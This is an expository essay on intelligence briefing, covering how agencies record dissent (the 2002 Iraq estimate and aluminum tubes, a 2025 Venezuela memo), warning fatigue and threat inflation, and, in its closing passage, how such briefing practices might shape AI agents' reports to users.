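During coordination, an agency that objects to a passage comments on the draft and then tries to persuade the other agencies at the joint meeting. If that fails, it may explain its disagreement with a judgment in a dissent note. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence quotes Sherman Kent's explanation that an estimate belonged to the director of central intelligence, who then led all the agencies. The agency heads could not outvote the director, but they could record their own views in a footnote.

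Better wording can settle many objections, such as the CIA specialist's complaint about the line on Iraq's chemical industry in the 2002 estimate.

Representatives may also agree on a sentence because it avoids their dispute, as Kent's colleagues did with "a serious possibility". In the 2002 estimate, for example, all the agencies agreed that about 25,000 centrifuges made from tubes of the size Iraq was trying to buy could produce enough uranium for roughly two bombs a year. (Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate out the kind used in bombs.) The Energy Department could accept the arithmetic, but its analysts thought it unlikely that anyone could get such a plant to work.

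The test for cutting caveats also applies to dissent. The agency should dissent if its own view could lead the principal to a different decision. Otherwise, it can accept the compromise.

Agencies also need time to dissent. In 2002 the representatives met on September 25, and the agency heads approved the estimate six days later. A State Department analyst doubted that Iraq's small drone was meant for biological weapons but did not join the Air Force's dissent. The analyst later blamed the speed of the process. So readers can't assume that an agency agrees with the text just because it didn't record a dissent.

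ODNI's Directive 203 now requires analysts to point out to readers any significant differences between agencies, but it does not specify where on the page.

### Where a hurried reader finds the dissent

Agencies recorded their dissents on Iraq in several ways. The table draws on the Senate report and the declassified U.S. intelligence community's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002).

| Form | Example | What a reader had to do to find it |
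|---|---|---|
| Named view beside the judgment | Energy on Iraq's aluminum tubes, 22 words in parentheses | Read the judgment |
| Footnote or separate point | The Air Force on the drone | Read on past the judgment |
| Text box | State's intelligence bureau on the nuclear program, about 320 words | Finish the key judgments, or follow a pointer in the first paragraph |
| Annex | State's bureau on uranium from Africa | Turn to page 84, 60 pages after the claim |
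| Separate paper | State's bureau on the tubes | Obtain another document, published eight days later |

The first form is probably the safest for a hurried reader. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, probability ranges likewise worked best beside the probability word. But a parenthesis has little room for reasons, so an agency can put its disagreement and main reason beside the judgment, and the rest of its reasoning in a box.

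The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". In the rush, this dissent ended up by accident in the annex, in the section on aluminum tubes.

### The aluminum tubes

In early 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminum alloy, each 81 millimeters across. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose. On April 10 the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use" except in enriching uranium. The next day the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, argued that Iraq more likely wanted them for something else, such as rockets. By May the department had found that Iraq had bought similar tubes before for its 81-millimeter rockets, and had 66,737 of those tubes in 1996.

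The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sets out the dispute in detail. These were some of the main points:

| Evidence | The CIA's reading | Energy's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Close to a centrifuge that Gernot Zippe designed in the 1950s | Zippe's tubes were about a third as long, with walls no more than 1 mm thick |
| Precision | Far beyond what rockets need | Inexperienced engineers copying a foreign rocket often ask for too much precision |
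| Price, up to $17.50 a tube | High enough to suggest a project of national importance | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27 for similar tubes |
| Quantity | Iraq was overbuying to be sure of enough good tubes | Turning 60,000 tubes into centrifuges would take Iraq well over a decade |
| Hidden buyer | Typical of Iraq's earlier nuclear purchases | Iraq also had to hide purchases for ordinary weapons |

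At the September meeting, Energy's analysts asked which centrifuge design Iraq was supposed to be building. A CIA analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that it was impossible to say. State's bureau accepted Energy's technical case and added that Iraq was making unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret, which fits poorly with the CIA's point about the hidden buyer.

The two sides had hardly confronted each other before then. From July 2001 to July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes, none with new support for its conclusion. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read them. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified that he did not hear of the dispute until mid-September 2002, almost a year and a half after it began. The council's staff then took the majority's text on the tubes from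 a CIA paper, so Energy and State's bureau were objecting to a draft their opponents had written.

According to the estimate, "most agencies" believed that the tubes and some other purchases were compelling evidence of a revived enrichment program. But the agencies that analyze intelligence from all sources had split evenly on the tubes, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau on the other. The majority came from counting two agencies that mainly collect intelligence, one through intercepts and the other through satellite pictures.

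Naming the agencies would have let readers weigh their expertise, but this would not have settled the question. The National Ground Intelligence Center, which specializes in conventional ground weapons, agreed with the CIA that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. Its analyst later told the committee's staff that he had not known the specifications of the Italian rocket Iraq was copying and had not read any of Energy's papers.

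The two dissenting agencies also disagreed about whether Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. Energy thought it was, partly because Iraq was trying to buy magnets, and its parenthesis began by agreeing with the majority on this. A reader could easily conclude that the tubes hardly mattered. State's bureau considered the tubes central to the case for a revived program, and did not find that case convincing. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls Energy the "only consistent bright spot" in the affair, but State's bureau was right about the tubes and also right to doubt that the program had been revived.

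UN nuclear inspectors investigated in early 2003 and found 13,000 finished rockets made from older tubes of the same alloy. They also found Iraqi records that linked each demand for more precision to an engineer's attempt to improve the rocket. They could not completely exclude a plan for centrifuges, but everything they found fitted rockets. On March 7, about two weeks before the invasion began, their director told the Security Council that they had no evidence of any other use.

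### Who read that far

Both dissents on the tubes were in the key judgments, so a reader could find them without reading the full estimate. If Waas's account of the one-page President's Summary is right, Bush read about the doubts too. The New York Times quotes Tenet as saying "alternative views were shared" with the administration after the agencies had drafted the estimate.

The uranium dissent, which included the words "highly dubious", was in an annex and was easier to miss. White House officials said in July 2003 that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had read the whole estimate, including that annex. Bush had cited the uranium claim in his State of the Union address that January.

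The evidence on Congress is weaker. Congressional aides who guarded the classified copies told reporters in 2004 that only a handful of senators had read past the summary, though more senators later said they had. Someone who relied on the public white paper would have learned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that those specialists included the government's nuclear experts.

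Later papers dropped the dissents altogether. On December 17, 2002, CIA analysts finished a review of Iraq's declaration to the United Nations about its weapons. They called it a "U.S. Analysis" in the title, and it went to the president. The analysts faulted Iraq for failing to explain the tubes and the uranium, but left out the objections from Energy and State. A State analyst complained by email that neither department had seen the text. The complaint reached the CIA on December 23, but the talking points of December 30 still left out both departments' views.

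The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* adds that administration officials played down both agencies' views of the tubes before the war. Placing a dissent more prominently can help a principal who would otherwise miss it, but not one who has read it and prefers the majority view.

### What a useful dissent contains

A principal can do little with "some analysts disagree". A dissenting agency should state exactly what it disputes, what evidence would settle the question, and how the answer would affect the decision. Energy could have written:

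> The Energy Department judges that the tubes are for rockets, not centrifuges. Iraq told inspectors in 1996 that it used the same tubes in rockets. Testing the metal of Iraq's remaining tubes would show whether that is true. If it is, the main evidence for a revived enrichment program is much weaker.

Inspectors could run this test. The CIA's centrifuge specialist believed they had already tested the old tubes and found that they were not made of the strong alloy, but the inspectors had tested other tubes. When they tested the right ones, after the dispute became public in the fall of 2002, the metal matched. A member of Congress who knew in October that inspectors could check this would have had a reason to ask for the result before supporting a war.

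The CIA instead ran its own tests without consulting Energy. Its first report described a tube spinning at 90,000 revolutions per minute for two hours. A corrected version put the time at 65 minutes and disclosed that this was the only one of 31 tests to reach that speed with no apparent damage. A working centrifuge would have to run that fast for years. When the committee's staff asked why Energy had not taken part, the CIA specialist answered, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." Agencies that disagree should settle on a test together before either knows the result.

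A dissent can mislead by making a weak view look equal to a strong one. In August 2002, officials working for the Pentagon's policy office briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld on what they saw as extensive cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaida. They later briefed CIA Director George Tenet and White House officials. Tenet's version left out a slide criticizing the intelligence agencies' methods, which the others saw, so he had no chance to answer it. Analysts invited one of the briefers to add footnotes to a CIA draft on Iraq and al-Qaida, but she refused, partly because she was working for a policy office. Footnotes would have made her objections easier to judge by putting them beside the evidence they disputed.

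An agency may also dissent to protect itself. If it objects to every firm judgment and offers none of its own, nobody can prove it wrong. The first half of State's text box could look self-protective, because the bureau declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb and conceded that Iraq might be pursuing one. That fairly described the thin evidence but gave a principal little to plan with. In the second half, the bureau judged that the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets, a claim inspectors could check.

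Written disagreement is also useful to politicians. Warner (2019) suggests in *Politicization and Advantage* that senators may have requested the 2002 estimate partly to get material they could use against Bush's Iraq policy. Days after receiving it, Democratic senators released a letter from Tenet that seemed to contradict the president on the threat from Iraq. The evidence about their motive is circumstantial, and Warner acknowledges that senators facing a vote on war had every right to request the estimate. Still, an administration that expects opponents to use disagreement this way has a reason to prefer agencies that appear united.

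### Devil's advocates

An organization can also order someone to disagree. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a small unit to argue against the service's own assessments. An assigned critic, or devil's advocate, risks less by objecting and can defend a possibility that no colleague believes. But readers know the critic would have objected whatever the evidence, so they can easily discount the argument.

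Outsiders can't easily judge how much the Israeli unit has helped, because its work is mostly secret. It existed when Hamas surprised Israel on October 7, 2023, so it does not always prevent surprise. One failure does not make it useless, though, since any errors it prevented would be much less visible.

American experience suggests that readers need to know what analysts were asked to do. The red team in the bin Laden case had orders to doubt the evidence. In 2002 the CIA's head of analysis gave the opposite kind of assignment, asking for a paper on Iraq and al-Qaida that would "lean far forward" and make as much of the evidence as possible. An introductory note called the paper's approach "purposefully aggressive" and mentioned that some analysts saw only "sporadic, wary contacts" between the two.

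The CIA's Middle East analysts had not agreed to the paper and thought the note understated how much they disagreed with it. Four days after publication, the agency's ombudsman received a confidential complaint that the paper was misleading because it did not make their disagreement clear. Readers of a deliberately one-sided argument also need to know what the regular analysts believe.

### The Venezuela memo

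In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. He claimed Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. In a memo dated April 7, the National Intelligence Council judged that the Venezuelan government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States.

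FBI analysts agreed with that judgment but partially dissented, because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate to the United States and had used them as proxies abroad. Most other agencies did not find it credible that Venezuela's leaders were directing or enabling the migration. The dissent was useful because it separated what some officials might have done from what the government had ordered. It gave the administration some support, but did not back the claim that Maduro's government was in charge of the gang.

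The memo became public in May. That month Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, dismissed Mike Collins, the council's acting head, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office said she was working to end the politicization of intelligence. Critics saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome judgment. The council had printed the FBI's view, which was more favorable to the administration, alongside its own. That weakens the charge that its leaders had slanted the memo but does not disprove it.

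### Fewer joint assessments

In November 2026 Banco and Landay reported that the CIA had stopped co-authoring the council's assessments the year before, amid a dispute with Gabbard's office. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for subjects such as Iran and Russia. The CIA still shared intelligence with the council and worked with it on some reports, but CIA analysts concentrated on their own papers. Two people familiar with the matter said the council had slowed its production. Five current and former officials said none of its assessments since the CIA stopped co-authoring them had focused on the war in Iran.

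The agencies dispute this account. The CIA said it takes full part in the council's assessments and in the President's Daily Brief. An ODNI official said the number of assessments had stayed close to "historic trendlines". Another US official conceded that Gabbard had not used the council but said Jay Clayton, the current director, recognized its value. A yearly count of assessments would show whether production had fallen, but not whether the CIA had written any of the text.

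Officials told Banco and Landay that some analysts avoid findings the White House would dislike. The White House did not respond to their request for comment. If the officials are right, some disagreements never reach a coordination meeting, so no rule about dissent notes can bring them to a reader's attention.

Separate papers can also hide a disagreement that analysts have put in writing. Until September 2002 Tenet could have given Bush only the CIA's view of the tubes, because he didn't know Energy had spent more than a year arguing against it. If the CIA and the council now write separately about Iran, a president who reads only one paper may not learn that the other has a different conclusion.

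## Repeated warnings, false alarms and exaggerated threats

A leader may understand a warning but dismiss it because the last few came to nothing, a problem called warning fatigue. Threat inflation is the opposite problem, in which analysts or officials present a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. Both are easier to understand after calculating how often a good warning should turn out to be wrong.

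### When a warning pays

Suppose that missing an attack does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that a timely warning prevents the damage. If the chance of an attack is *p* and a false alarm does one unit of harm, staying silent does 20*p* units of harm on average and warning does 1 − *p*. Warning does less harm when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). An analyst should therefore warn of an attack that has a 10% chance of happening, although nine out of ten such warnings will be false alarms.

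Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tense situations end in an attack. The analysts raise the alarm in 90% of those 20 and in 10% of the other 980.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alerts, about 16%, come before a real attack, but that is still more than three times the 4.8% at which acting becomes worthwhile. A leader who acts on every alert loses 138 units through 98 false alarms and two missed attacks, while one who ignores them all loses 400 units through the 20 attacks. An attack is also almost 70 times as likely after an alert as without one.

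A leader who learns only from outcomes will find it hard to see this value, because there is a 43% chance that the first five alerts will all be false and a 19% chance that the first ten will be. A leader who assumes each new alert is false will usually be right, and will grow more confident each time until the attack comes. But an alert is worth acting on if its chance of being right is above 4.8%, even though it will probably prove false. By the Beta method from the convoy example, a leader who starts at Beta(1, 1), with no idea how good the alerts are, would need to see 20 false alarms in a row before ignoring the next alert became the better choice. With these analysts, the chance that the first 20 alerts will all be false is about 3%.

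The warning record can also look worse than it is. Ikani (2025) points out in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of how to judge warnings, that most successful warnings look like false alarms because they give leaders time to avert the threat. If the response to the 18 correct alerts deters six of the attackers, the leader sees only 12 attacks after 116 alerts.

Other attacks come late. Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, a paper the CIA has declassified, cites data on 162 operations for which the attacker had set a date. About 44% started late, 5% early and 51% on schedule. Hitler reportedly postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times. Hans Oster, a senior German counterintelligence officer, told the Dutch about nearly every date, including the last, May 10, 1940. By then the Dutch had stopped believing the warnings and did not alert their forces. The Belgians had also received many warnings but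 put their army on general alert, so repeated warnings do not inevitably stop people from responding.

Sometimes a leader is right to discount a warning. For at least a year before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, about one report a month gave a date for the attack. Grabo sees no reason why analysts should have given more weight to the report that gave a June date than to the others, since the sources were doubtful and the enemy may have planted some or all of them.

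### Israel in 1973

In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, a spy for Israel and son-in-law of Egypt's former president, warned that Egypt would start a war in mid-May. Brookings' *Enigma* describes what followed. Israeli military intelligence put the chance of an attack at "very low", but the army called up some reserves and moved a few units forward. No attack came. On October 3, with Egyptian and Syrian forces massing on two fronts, Aryeh Shalev, the head of research at military intelligence, briefed Prime Minister Golda Meir. He reminded her that his service had been right in May, and he again judged the risk to be low. Egypt and Syria attacked three days later.

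The false alarm had made the doubters look like better forecasters, which is slightly different from making leaders tired of warnings. But when wars are rare, correctly predicting peace once is very weak evidence of skill. In the example above, someone who always predicts peace is right 98% of the time. The comparison with May should also have worried Meir, because Syria had 250 tanks and two batteries of antiaircraft missiles near the front in May, and 850 tanks and 31 batteries by October.

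There may not have been much of an alarm in May. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), which draws on minutes of government and general staff meetings, argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, and that they called up the reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. They did take the longer-term danger seriously, and ordered the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer.

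The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. First, analysts held to a fixed belief, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not attack until it could bomb Israel's airfields and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Second, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves, and commanders built their plans on that promise. Third, analysts explained Syria's buildup as defensive and Egypt's as an exercise. The commission did not list fatigue after the false alarm in May as a reason.

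According to Copple (2024) in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Egypt had encouraged the last mistake by holding yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing troops there. This is a form of fatigue, but it affected the analysts watching the troops more than the leaders who read the assessments. The leaders' own intelligence service mostly told them that war was unlikely.

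The fixed belief probably explains most of the failure. Zusia Keniezer, who ran military intelligence's Jordan desk, took seriously a warning that King Hussein of Jordan gave Meir in person on September 25, and concluded that war with Egypt and Syria was coming soon. Shalev called him an "alarmist". Shalev may have grown more confident because of the events of May, but the belief was older, and his service had already dismissed Marwan's warning in April because of it.

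### The summer of 2001

The United States had many warnings before al-Qaida's attacks of September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* counts more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden in the President's Daily Brief between January 20 and September 10. In late June, intelligence agencies warned of a high probability of near-term "spectacular" attacks. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the national security adviser that a major attack was likely in July.

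Some officials doubted the reports, and Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, suggested that bin Laden might be testing American reactions. On June 30 analysts were already defending their warnings in the brief's more widely distributed companion, with an article titled "Bin Ladin Threats Are Real". July 4, a date that had particularly worried officials, passed without incident. On July 27 Clarke reported that the surge in intelligence about an attack had stopped, but added that, according to one report, the attackers had only postponed it for a few months.

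The August 6 item, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", was the 36th that year on bin Laden or al-Qaida, roughly one every five or six days. It was the first about a possible attack inside the United States. The CIA wrote it because President George W. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed there.

Most of the dated evidence in the item came from 1997 to 1999, including bin Laden's television interviews, a failed plot against Los Angeles airport, and an uncorroborated 1998 report that bin Laden wanted to hijack an American aircraft. The more recent evidence came near the end. The FBI had seen suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. In May a caller had told a US embassy that bin Laden's supporters were in the United States planning attacks with explosives.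 The FBI was running about 70 investigations that it considered related to bin Laden.

The analysts gave no date, specific target, probability or confidence level, and did not explain how the danger had changed since the previous 35 items. Two of the analysts involved saw the item as a chance to tell the president that the threat was current and serious. Bush told the commission that it was historical, and remembered finding the 70 investigations heartening. So he may have misunderstood the warning rather than grown tired of it. The National Security Council held no meeting about the item.

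The government's behavior that summer suggests that officials had not simply grown tired of warnings. They put US troops in six countries on the highest level of alert, sent ships out of port in Bahrain and closed the embassy in Yemen. They kept the alert going after July 4. The United States and its partners also acted against al-Qaida cells in 20 countries, and may have prevented attacks on two or three embassies. Someone who counted only the attacks that took place would have classed those warnings as false alarms.

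Nearly all of this activity took place abroad, because officials expected the attack there. The specific threats in Bush's spring briefings were all overseas. On July 2 the FBI told police forces that it had no information indicating a credible threat of attack in the United States, though it could not rule one out. When domestic agencies met Clarke three days later, several officials left believing they could not pass the warning to their field offices. An immigration official asked for a summary she could share and never received one. The expectation of an attack abroad and poor communication at home therefore explain how little was done domestically better than fatigue does. Fatigue may still have contributed in August, when the 36th item had to stand out from the 35 before it.

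### Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

American and British intelligence agencies warned about three months ahead that Russia would attack Ukraine. The US government believed the warnings, but the French and German governments did not. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on February 24, 2022, and had a difficult journey home by road.

Repetition alone does not explain the disbelief, because Washington heard the repeated warnings too and did not tire of them. Ikani attributes much of the disbelief to earlier American failures, above all the claims about Iraq's weapons two decades before. A French insider said American intelligence had a reputation in France for being "prone to political manipulation". The United States had also failed to foresee how quickly Kabul would fall in 2021. The false alarm over Iraq and the missed warning about Kabul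 both reduced trust in the same agencies. This distrust differs from fatigue with warnings about Ukraine, because American analysts could not have prevented it by warning less often that winter. Copple gives a different explanation, that France and Germany refused to believe Vladimir Putin was serious about invading. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people who trust a source less will also hold on longer to what they already believe.

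There is less evidence of fatigue before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan for such an attack, called Jericho Wall. Fourteen months before the attack, officials in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, dismissed the plan as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". Copple blames the belief that the plan was too sophisticated for Hamas and that Hamas would not risk the Israeli response. Copple describes no run of false alarms that could have caused fatigue, so the case looks more like the conception of 1973 than a result of too many warnings.

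### Evidence from weather warnings

Historical cases cannot show what a leader would have done after fewer false alarms. Researchers have tested the effect of false alarms mainly on the public's response to weather warnings. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and many forecasters worry that this will lead people to stop taking cover. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) cite a 1984 work by Shlomo Breznitz for the idea that false alarms make people less responsive, but note that much of the older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect.

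The economists Simmons and Sutter did find that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. They compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for the strength of each tornado and the length of the warning. Expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher where the share of false warnings was higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much areas differ. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of warnings were false, and the forecaster James Spann has no doubt that this cost lives in 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But death counts do not show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

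Trainor and colleagues asked people who had been under a tornado warning what they had done, within a month of each event. In a county where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower. They called this the first direct statistical evidence of the link and urged caution about it.

The link is harder to explain because, after allowing for other factors, the researchers found that people in counties with more false alarms did not think they had more of them. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Experience of false alarms may change people's behavior even if they don't keep count, or the counties may differ in some way the researchers did not measure.

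Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, used four online surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false alarm ratio and how residents responded to warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter or other precautions. The region may partly explain why these results differ from Trainor's. On average, about 87% of warnings in the respondents' counties were false, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning over five years had been false. The study therefore had few places with mostly accurate warnings to compare with the rest.

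An experiment avoids the problem of differences between counties. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze. They saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer aid, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the 354 participants became less willing to follow the advice after more false alarms, but the effect was only moderate. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a cry wolf effect, because lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both findings can be true if frequent false alarms damage trust but a modest reduction from the usual rate does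 little to restore it.

The cry-wolf effect seems real in some settings but smaller than the fable suggests. None of these researchers studied national leaders, who, unlike people who hear only a siren, can ask a briefer why the last warning came to nothing. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the evacuation siren in the town of Carnation repeatedly sounded by mistake, and that each time the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else had come.

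Other differences make warning fatigue more dangerous for leaders. A family that shelters after a false tornado warning loses part of an evening. Calling up Israel's reserves in 1973 would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war, so Israeli leaders had strong reasons to hope that a warning was wrong. An enemy can also deliberately create false alarms, as Egypt did with its military exercises.

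### Why analysts exaggerate

After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, from their posts. Analysts who see colleagues lose their jobs over missed attacks but not over false alarms have a reason to warn more often than their leaders would want.

Suppose the analysts in the earlier example warned more readily. They would detect 19 of the 20 attacks instead of 18, but they would raise false alarms in 15% of the harmless cases instead of 10%, or 147 times instead of 98. The leader would save 20 units from the extra attack detected and lose 49 to the extra false alarms. But if a missed attack harms an analyst's career 100 times as much as a false alarm does, the analyst would still benefit. Only 11% of the alerts would be followed by an attack, which would give the leader more reason to stop listening.

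Blame can also fall on people who warn. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, using the commission's declassified records, that an Israeli intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning shortly before the war that Syria would attack. Analysts take a risk if they contradict the accepted view before an attack, but are blamed afterward if they defended it. Agencies may therefore overcorrect for their last failure. In November 1990 US agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that its program was far more advanced than they had thought. In *Case Study*, the presidential commission on Iraq's weapons calls this discovery "humbling" and says it strongly influenced later estimates. The agencies then overestimated the program in 2002, which was one reason the French and Germans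 doubted them in 2022.

Alarming reports are also more likely to get some of a leader's limited time. The same commission, known as the WMD Commission, found in a later chapter that the staff of the President's Daily Brief favored issues that were urgent or that interested the president. The staff often answered a reader's question with another item, so one official's curiosity could produce a series of items. Such feedback keeps the brief relevant, but other readers might take the number of items as a sign that the threat was more serious.

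Repetition can feel like confirmation, too. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that a country is hiding a weapon. A source then reports that it is, and such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of about 31%. If five daily items repeat the same report and the leader counts each as new evidence, the odds quadruple five times, and the leader becomes about 99% sure even though all five items came from one source.

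### The daily briefs on Iraq

The commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, found this pattern in the daily briefs about Iraq. It called them, "if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced" than the October 2002 estimate. The briefs' headlines and constant repetition made a few sources look like many reports that confirmed one another, according to a passage that the White House (2005) later quoted. The White House used the commission's report to defend the president, arguing that the intelligence he received was not markedly different from what Congress received.

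The WMD Commission concluded that the briefs probably made analysts' judgments seem more certain than they should have. It had seen only a limited selection of the briefs, and it inferred their effect on readers without measuring it. The commission gave examples of how the briefs misled. Analysts used information from a known fabricator months after another agency had issued a notice about him. They attributed claims to several sources without explaining that the claims rested very heavily on one. They sometimes dismissed information that contradicted the usual view as an Iraqi cover story, without giving a reason.

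The briefs may also have changed how officials read the estimate. An official who had seen confident headlines for months could take the estimate's confidence levels to be higher than the analysts intended, and better key judgments alone could not have solved that problem.

Repeated warnings made some readers more skeptical in 1940 and 2001, but seem to have made readers more certain in the Iraq case. The difference may be that readers tire of warnings only when they see earlier ones fail. When a warning predicts an attack in July and none comes, readers can see that it was wrong. A quiet month gave them no such reason to doubt that Iraq was hiding weapons, and little else could have visibly disproved the claim until UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002.

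### Keeping warnings credible

Giving a probability is the remedy with the most experimental support. According to InsuranceNewsNet's report on LeClerc and Joslyn's work, warnings of bad weather are most effective when they include one. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* tested a similar idea in a game where players weighed the cost of a precaution against a possible loss. Players were more likely to take the precaution when the forecast gave probabilities than when it only told them to act, because advice alone lost credibility after a false alarm. A forecast with both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecaster had used probabilities to reach a recommendation, without stating the probabilities, helped little.

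A leader who was told of a 15% chance has less reason to feel misled when nothing happens. But a probability helps only if it is roughly right. In October 1973, Israeli analysts rated the danger of war "low" and even "lower than low" shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked.

Analysts can also state what has changed since the last warning. On October 3, 1973, Shalev could have told Meir that Syria had more than three times as many tanks near the front as in May. The item of August 6, 2001 could have begun with the recent surveillance in New York and the call in May, with the interviews from the 1990s later. Analysts should also explain what became of the previous warning. A postponed attack calls for a different response from one that was never planned, as Clarke recognized in his note of July 27. If there is no new source, analysts should say so.

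A warning is easier to act on when analysts connect it to a particular decision. They can do this without recommending policy, by saying which choices depend on the judgment. Cheap precautions make sense at lower probabilities than expensive ones. With the costs used earlier, a step that costs a tenth as much as a full alert and would prevent a quarter of the damage is worth taking when the chance of an attack is above about 2%.

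A leader does not have to believe a warning to take a sensible precaution. In 1973 Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, thought war was unlikely, but after King Hussein's warning he sent reinforcements to the Golan Heights, facing Syria. Brookings credits them with averting defeat there. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had also accepted that war was improbable, but on October 5 he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) concludes that Elazar had a clear approach to managing risk. The Agranat Commission still thought he should have recommended calling up some of the reserves several days earlier, even on the intelligence he had.

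A record of past warnings protects analysts just as a record of other forecasts does. It should include cases where analysts gave no warning as well as those where they did, and mark which attacks the enemy postponed and which the response probably prevented. But the record would take a long time to become informative. If an agency issues ten warnings of events that each have a 15% chance, there is a 20% chance that none will happen, so ten warnings are too few for a leader to tell a good agency from one that exaggerates threats. For coups and invasions, even ten warnings may take years to collect.

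### Judging a warning

Ikani proposes judging a warning on three questions instead of calling it simply a success or a failure. Did analysts understand the threat in time? Did the warning reach the people who could act? Did they take it seriously and consider what to do? Each answer gets one of five grades, from full success to complete failure. A warning can succeed fully even if the attack happens, and Ikani counts the US government's own warnings about Ukraine in 2022 as a success. Applied to the other cases, the scheme gives roughly these results:

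| Case | Analysis | Communication | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Significant failure: the official estimate called war unlikely until the last morning, although some analysts disagreed | Significant failure: leaders had hours instead of days | Moderate: leaders trusted a wrong estimate, then mobilized quickly |
| United States, 2001 | Moderate: analysts expected a major attack but lacked a time and place | Moderate: the warnings reached the president but few domestic offices | Moderate: officials acted abroad and did little at home |
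| Paris and Berlin, 2022 | Near or full success by American and British analysts | Near or full success | Significant failure: the governments did not believe the warnings |

The grades help identify what to reform. Israel needed better analysis in 1973. American analysts in 2022 could have gained little with the French by sharing more intelligence on Russian troops, unless they could also persuade them to trust it.

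Reception is the hardest to grade, because leaders can have good reasons for setting a warning aside. Ikani allows for this by counting a warning as politically successful if leaders dismiss it on its merits, but an outsider can rarely tell whether they did. President Trump's dismissal of the warnings about Iran in 2026, for example, could count as a considered judgment or a failure to listen, depending on which account of the meetings one believes. It is also unclear how the scheme would grade a warning that an event had a 15% chance of happening if the event then didn't happen.

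## Which briefing practices could serve AI agents

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service for observing and sense-making that they cannot do firsthand. People delegate work to AI agents in much the same way.

Six briefing practices could improve the reports that AI agents send back. Researchers have tested parts of some of them on language models, the systems that agents run on. The case for the others rests on human analysts' experience.

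| Practice | What an agent would do | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion first | Open with what the user needs to know to decide | Proposal, with some evidence on length |
| Defined probability terms | Put a number beside the word | Tests of what models take the words to mean; proposal for agents' reports |
| Separate confidence | State what it tested, read or assumed | Tests with quiz questions; proposal for longer work |
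| Recorded dissent | Report a reviewer's objection beside the claim | Proposal |
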